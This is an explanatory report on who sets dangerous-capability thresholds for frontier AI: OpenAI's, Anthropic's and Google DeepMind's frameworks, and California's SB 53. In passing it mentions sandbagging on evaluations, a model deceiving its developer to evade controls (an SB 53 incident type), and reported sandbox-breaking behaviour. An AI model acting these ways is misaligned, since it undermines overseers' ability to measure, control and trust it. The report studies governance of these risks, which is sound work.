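# Who sets dangerous-capability thresholds and evaluation methods when AI developers define them

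## What a threshold is, and what a regulator can leave to the firm

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of AI model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, write these thresholds for abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people or do enormous economic damage. Several governments have since passed laws that rely on these thresholds. The laws mostly let the developer decide where to set each threshold and how to test for it, then require it to follow what it wrote.

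OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous cybersecurity capability, High and, above it, Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems, with no human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

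OpenAI first used the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had.

OpenAI chose this threshold and tests for it, and its August warning rested on internal evaluations. The company derives its thresholds from accounts of how harm could come about, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves those accounts. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Outsiders have a smaller role. OpenAI takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government, where it sees fit, when it decides which risks to track. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*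 (2026) said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay the model.

### Capability and risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Regulators in older industries have long set risk thresholds, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. An AI counterpart might cap how far a system may raise the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of damage.

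The same model can cross a capability threshold and stay under a risk threshold. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that no release may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A developer's model can write zero-day exploits unaided, which puts it over the capability threshold. Analysts estimate that open access would raise the chance of an attack by 2 points. The developer then restricts exploit-writing to vetted security firms and monitors everyone else, and the analysts estimate that these measures would cut the added risk by 97%, to 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 points. That is under the limit, although the model is as capable as before. If the measures cut the added risk by only 90%, the increase would be 0.2 points, which is over the limit. At present, nobody can reliably tell in advance whether the cut will be 90% or 97%.

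Astra's release followed the same pattern, but without the numbers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, the company released a model it had just placed at Critical and had strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's stated condition for going ahead is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition gives the severity part of a risk threshold, but OpenAI sets no number for likelihood, so an outsider cannot tell whether Astra's release stayed below a risk threshold.

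Developers mostly use capability thresholds because the alternatives are worse in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, presents them as a compromise between thresholds based on training computation and thresholds based on estimated risk. Training computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so it works best as a first filter. The EU's AI Act uses it that way when it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Risk estimates relate directly to harm, but AI has no accident record like aviation's from which to calculate them. Koessler and her colleagues reach a similar position. They would have developers use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because expected-harm calculations are still so unreliable.

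An evaluation is a test or set of tests for judging whether a model has reached a threshold. The hard part is elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, surrounding software or extra training to get the model to show everything it can do. If testers do this badly, the model looks weaker than it is. A model may also perform differently under test than in real use, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". If that happens, OpenAI plans to work around the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

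Safeguards are measures that reduce risk once a model reaches a threshold, such as access limits, monitoring, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets out its thresholds and safeguards, and who decides.

Anthropic and OpenAI had written frameworks of this kind by 2023, following an idea from the research organisation METR. Sixteen companies jointly promised to publish such frameworks in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each agreed, in the UK government's summary, to set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds. The companies would set the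 thresholds themselves, with input from trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They could define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. The UK government also announced that 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

### Five decisions

A system of thresholds involves five decisions. OpenAI made all five for the Critical cyber level, and a public authority could in principle have made any of them.

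| Decision | OpenAI's answer | What a public authority could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | List the harms in law |
| Where the threshold lies | The wording of High and Critical | Set one level for every developer |
| Which test | Evaluations that its own team develops or adopts | Name a test protocol |
| Who judges the result | Advisory group, leadership, board committee | Appoint a government body or an external auditor |
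| What follows | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until it has specified adequate ones | Order a delay, restrict release, impose a fine |

The choice of risks is easy to overlook because it comes before any testing, but a developer could comply with every threshold it has and still have none for the harm that occurs. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. One is that the company can build or adopt a test that closely follows the potential for harm, and another is that the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats on a secondary list and sets no High or Critical level for them.

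Delegation here means letting the regulated firm make a decision that the regulator could have made. A regulator can delegate any one of the five decisions and keep the rest. Before 2008, for instance, bank supervisors fixed the standard for capital and let banks supply the measurements from their own models. But the decisions affect each other. A strict threshold with a lenient test is in effect a lenient threshold, so a regulator that fixes the level and lets the firm choose the test may have less control than it thinks.

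### Three ways to write the rule

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual choice between rules and principles with speed limits. A government can forbid driving above 70 miles per hour on motorways, or it can require people to drive at a reasonable speed. The first is rule-based regulation, in which policymakers settle the content in advance and checking compliance is mostly mechanical. The second is principle-based regulation, in which the driver interprets the duty and the regulator judges case by case. In AI, a rule might name a protocol that every developer must run before release, while a principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure". Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and think the right point on it can differ from one requirement to the next.

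Frontier AI law mostly requires each developer to write a safety policy, publish it and keep to it, as if drivers had to set their own speed limits. Some scholars call this management-based regulation and regard it as a variety of principle-based regulation, while others consider the two distinct. The difference matters for enforcement. Under a bare principle, the regulator has to argue about what "reasonable" means. If the firm must write a plan, the regulator can compare its conduct with that text, almost as mechanically as a speed camera checks a car against the limit.

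A company's plan can look very much like a rule. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the Biosafety Levels that US health agencies publish for laboratories, but it wrote its levels itself. The same company plan can also serve several governments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's law and the EU's code of practice, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

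### Why leave it to the firm, and why not

The first reason to delegate to AI companies is that, as Schuett and colleagues argue, they have most of the relevant expertise and know which elicitation techniques work on their own models. Legislators and standards bodies know less and move slowly, so a detailed rule could lock a poor test into law. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, once it was clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, likewise advises policymakers to plan for changing their thresholds over time, and even for replacing the metric.

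OpenAI's own framework aged quickly. The company was rewriting it by August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This supports the argument about obsolescence, but it also illustrates the critics' concern that a firm required to stop at a threshold can revise it as its models get there. OpenAI said it was adding monitoring and raising safeguards, so the episode isn't evidence of loosening, but it does show that the company has the power to loosen its thresholds.

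Conflict of interest is the most obvious objection to delegation, and supporters of delegation mostly concede it. Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives a firm a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. Specific rules don't solve this, because firms can game them too, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions rules. A separate complaint is that each developer sets its own thresholds in its own terms, so nobody can compare them.

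Enforcement may be the weakest point, because a vague plan is hard to breach. A threshold that refers to "many" "hardened" systems, for example, leaves open how many systems are enough and how hardened they must be. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical only if it works without human intervention. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level, it described a model that works without a person guiding each step. Perhaps the company meant the same thing, but a model that needs occasional human help would meet the later wording and not the earlier one. Few people would object to the looser reading in this case, because it led to more safeguards, but a firm that interprets its own wording could also choose a narrower reading that leads to fewer.

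Schuett and colleagues recommend keeping requirements on thresholds and evaluations abstract for now, while regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. They also recommend urgently building regulatory capacity and introducing more specific rules over time. They already want specific rules on what developers must report to governments, because companies have reasons to withhold that information. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. They described evaluation as "more art than science" in 2024, and the balance of expertise may have shifted since.

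These claims can be tested. If the supporters are right, firms should set better thresholds than an outsider could and correct them sooner. Critics would instead expect disputes to depend on wording that the firm chose, and regulators to struggle to settle them.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can ask whether the firm followed its plan, whether the plan is adequate, and whether the measurement is correct. People often treat these as one question, but each requires different evidence.

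To find out whether a firm followed its plan, a regulator needs records of what the firm tested, when, and who signed off. Checking compliance is sometimes clerical work, but it can also require interpreting the plan. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, whereas the framework uses the word "halt" for a Critical model. Whether OpenAI departed from the framework depends on whether a model has "reached" a threshold when its developer cannot rule out that it has.

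Whether a plan is adequate is a separate question, because a firm can fully comply with a bad plan. To judge adequacy, an outsider needs a standard independent of the plan. Setting that standard means deciding how much risk people should bear for how much benefit. For this reason, Koessler and her colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, though they also want companies to start experimenting with their own.

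Checking a measurement requires access to the model, the test or the code. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed common capability limits for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account that draws on the news site TechCrunch. It proposed measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next stretch of text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores as a starting point, but they come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside can verify them.

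## The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all revising the documents that set their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI judged Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and was already writing a replacement. The three companies worry about much the same dangers, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. But they define their thresholds differently, and Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks.

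### Biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for helping people make biological weapons, so their wording is easiest to compare on this risk. Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) call its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The Google wording below comes from version 3.0, as reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Threshold | Operative words | Ability or harm | Number |
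|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon | Ability | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | Ability | Only in footnotes |
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Ability | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or produce a threat with no human help | Ability | None |
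| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help that leads to additional "expected harm at severe scale" | Both | None |

Google's wording is closest to a risk threshold, because it depends on how much extra harm the model's help would be expected to cause. But Google doesn't give a figure for "severe". The numbers in Anthropic's footnotes describe people and weapons rather than test scores. The specialists a CB-2 model could replace number in the hundreds, the team using it has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

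Each company also chooses its own baseline for measuring added danger. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 with the best AI models of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents a company from comparing each model with its slightly weaker predecessor and never finding much added danger. Companies label people's skill levels differently too. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Microsoft's framework calls someone with a STEM education "medium-skilled". Two companies could therefore get similar results from similar people and report them in terms that sound quite different.

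Choosing safeguards based on this wording takes judgement at every stage, as Anthropic's use of CB-2 illustrates. Anthropic has also changed the upper threshold, which in the 2025 policy concerned substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" and now concerns a well-funded team that uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic last revised the wording in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

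Anthropic does not name a test that determines whether a model has reached CB-2. Its first policy specified evaluations in advance, but since October 2024 its staff have instead had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained the change by saying that its best tests change too often to specify ahead of time, and that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot look up the score at which a model would cross the threshold.

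Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. Anthropic found that the model has reached CB-1 because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2.

Anthropic therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version, Fable 5. Anyone can use Fable, which has the stricter safeguards, while vetted individuals and organisations can get Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November versions work the same way. Fable 5.2's classifiers (automated filters on what the model will handle) block most biology research tasks, though in early testing they blocked about 40% fewer biology requests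 than Fable 5.1's did. Anthropic says the protection is just as strong.

Anthropic does have one measurable target for that protection. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding "jailbreaks", or ways round its biological and chemical filters, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declared the goal met in October, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Outside hackers supplied one side of that comparison, which makes it better evidence than a purely internal test, but Anthropic still designed the comparison and judged the result.

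If Anthropic had decided that the model was over CB-2, its own plan would have called for protections at least as strong as the existing ones, applied to more kinds of use, and for policy recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats. The company's recommendation for the whole industry is much more demanding and would probably require security at around the fourth of the five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so crossing CB-2 would change less than the wording of the threshold suggests.

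### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels also describe abilities and give no numbers. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a view it had reached only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It drew on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. OpenAI ran more evaluations before confirming that Astra met the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access".

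OpenAI slowed work on Astra while it was still unsure, whereas Anthropic was unsure about CB-2 and kept its existing safeguards. Both decisions may be right, but an outsider can't tell whether "cannot rule out" and "with some uncertainty" describe the same amount of doubt or very different amounts.

Outsiders can check a little more about GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI also rated Critical and released to a small group of vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI also said the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla can confirm or deny the Firefox claims, which no outsider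 can do for a score on an internal test.

METR listed cyber operations among the dangers that Anthropic's 2025 policy covered, but the policy set formal thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research. The current table of thresholds has no cyber entry. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles other legal requirements in separate documents. This explains why the policy is short, but not why it leaves out cyber, which OpenAI treats as one of its three main risks.

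Anthropic still tests for cyber ability and restricts it, but no threshold in its policy requires those safeguards. It described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and Fable's filters block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and exploit writing. Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access. It then recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Either change may have been sensible, but the policy has no cyber threshold to check it against.

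Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has at least one for cyber. Its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then set the level at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Google's own staff decide which routes to harm are foreseeable and which capabilities each one requires.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does contain numbers, and either of two developments would meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to produce still faster progress.

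Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Progress compounds, so a year at double pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

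OpenAI uses different measures for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Anthropic could therefore meet its threshold, a doubling, at a pace of research that leaves OpenAI well short of the fivefold speed-up for Critical.

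These thresholds depend partly on a company's research programme, so testing one model can't settle whether the company has met them. Anthropic has also found its definition hard to state precisely. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. On 8 July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It explained that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady trend might simply continue.

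*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes Anthropic's filings, describes how this definition was applied over the next few months. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold (9 to the power of 1.97), while the threshold requires 81-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

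In its system card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

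Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expected doublings makes sense because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time it shows up in a benchmark trend, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But it
leaves outsiders with even less to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

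Meeting the threshold triggers several of Anthropic's plans, including keeping comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work and using AI systems to search those logs for security threats. The policy also requires an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but says its newest released model hasn't met it, so whether the review requirement already applies depends on how the company reads its own definition. METR did review the relevant section of the August report.

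### Revisions and the charge of retreat

Anthropic's biggest change was to drop its commitment to pause development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original version as a commitment to pause development and deployment if safeguards were not ready before the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other developers do, recommendations for the whole industry, and a few promises that depend on what competitors do.

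Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level have adequate safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The policy does not require a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation that worries critics most.

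Anthropic justifies giving up a firm promise by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin says version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly steps the company had taken, including strict filtering of biology requests and delaying Mythos. Amodei has since announced another delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted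 the move. This is good evidence that Anthropic will still slow down by choice. It doesn't answer Calvin's objection, because outsiders can't hold the company to a voluntary delay as they could have held it to the old promise.

Smaller revisions raise a similar problem. In its running record of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Some tests weren't designed to show the required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold scale-up, and the next version replaced that margin with informal estimates. Anthropic also changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy and left out some basic elicitation techniques.

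Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and its reasons for the changes are plausible. Rushing tests makes them worse, and nobody could reliably measure the sixfold margin. Still, in two of the four cases the company missed a requirement and then loosened it. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the cases itself.

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for persuasion, for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the whole category in its 2025 rewrite because persuasion did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that much of the response has to come from society but rejects this as a reason for OpenAI to stop tracking the risk. OpenAI now partly covers the subject in its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a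 risk tier for harmful manipulation.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision that *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* links to competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement would at least alert outsiders, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met the other two conditions.

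Not every critic thought the rewrite was worse overall. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer link between evaluations and safeguards and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objects that the safeguards sections don't say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

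Google's revisions are harder to judge. With version 3.0 in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance and safeguards, and that it continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches those levels. A sharper definition can also be narrower, so that fewer models meet it, and Google published this version shortly before releasing Gemini 3 Pro. Google's stated reason is general and doesn't establish that it moved its cyber level to suit the new model, although the timing might suggest it.

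The April 2026 update added a second type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts this and a tougher security standard as improvements. But it calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Counting and grading the frameworks

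METR compared the published frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the document. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during evaluations. METR counted Anthropic among the eight with conditions for halting development, based on a 2025 policy that the company has since replaced.

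A count like this records whether a company has made a commitment, but not how demanding the commitment is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI tried to grade the same twelve companies in more detail. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

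Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this combined best practice and the median company was widest in governance (75% against 20%) and narrower in risk analysis (39% against 17%). This is perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but still have to invent some methods for analysing AI risk.

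The low scores should be read with caution because Stelling and colleagues compared a very young field with industries that have had decades to develop their standards. They also acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement. They graded written commitments, and a company can do more or less than it has committed to. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that still contained the pause commitment.

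Some findings don't depend much on the exact scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and several measured their risk against competitors' risk, which could allow standards to slip across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether its thresholds are set at the right level.

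## California's SB 53: a legal duty to follow a plan the developer writes

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, it was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The legislature chose which companies and dangers the law covers, but each company decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, how to test for that, and what to do about it.

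### What the legislature fixed

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates was above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to write a safety framework.

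The legislature also defined catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
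- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than it looks. A model that helps human hackers cause a billion dollars of damage would probably fall outside it, because the hackers are overseeing the attack. An earlier draft covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. It also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text requires a single incident, so a thousand separate million-dollar thefts might not qualify. The legislature also excluded losses in share value and risks from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form.

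Large frontier developers must publish their framework on their website. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

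Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already happened. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Reaching a dangerous-capability threshold is not an incident, though the July 2025 draft would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one.

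### What the developer decides

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its own models internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

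| Decision | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | The definition of catastrophic risk | Whether to cover anything more |
| Where the threshold lies | Nothing | The level, and how many levels to have |
| Which test | Nothing | The evaluations and how hard to push the model |
| Who judges the result | Nothing | Its own staff, or outsiders it selects |
| What follows | Disclosure, and penalties for breaking the framework | The safeguards, and whether to delay or stop |

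Developers also have some control over when they report. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing.

### What counts as a violation

A large frontier developer can violate SB 53 by failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, or failing to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million.

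The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The limit applies per violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each day of non-compliance separately, the maximum for a month would be thirty times higher than if it counted the month as one violation. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic reports, disclose incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

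The ban on false statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim can still be a violation. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework is in breach if the Attorney General persuades a court to read it differently. A disagreement of this kind about wording arose in 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

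The violations listed in SB 53 don't obviously cover a developer that writes a weak framework and follows it faithfully. For example, a developer could set its cyber threshold at a model able to shut down a national power grid unaided, and test for this once a year with a short questionnaire. It could publish all of this, do exactly what it promised and report the results honestly.

The Attorney General would have two arguments. The first is that the company has failed to publish a compliant framework, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks and the company's document doesn't meet that definition. This might work against a sham, or a framework with no thresholds, but it is hard to apply to a threshold that is merely too high. The second is that the company misled people, for instance by claiming that its framework keeps the public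 safe when its own staff had concluded otherwise. This could succeed, but the company can avoid the problem by claiming less. The legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put those words in its introductory findings, not in the list of duties.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may revise them at any time without anyone's approval. They must publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, along with a justification for the change, but SB 53 sets no standard that the justification must meet.

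Because a developer has 30 days to publish a change, it could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the company still had to follow the version on its website, but the law's text doesn't settle whether that is right. The company would struggle to hide the change for the whole month, though, because it must summarise its risk assessments by the day of release.

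### Two developers with the same model

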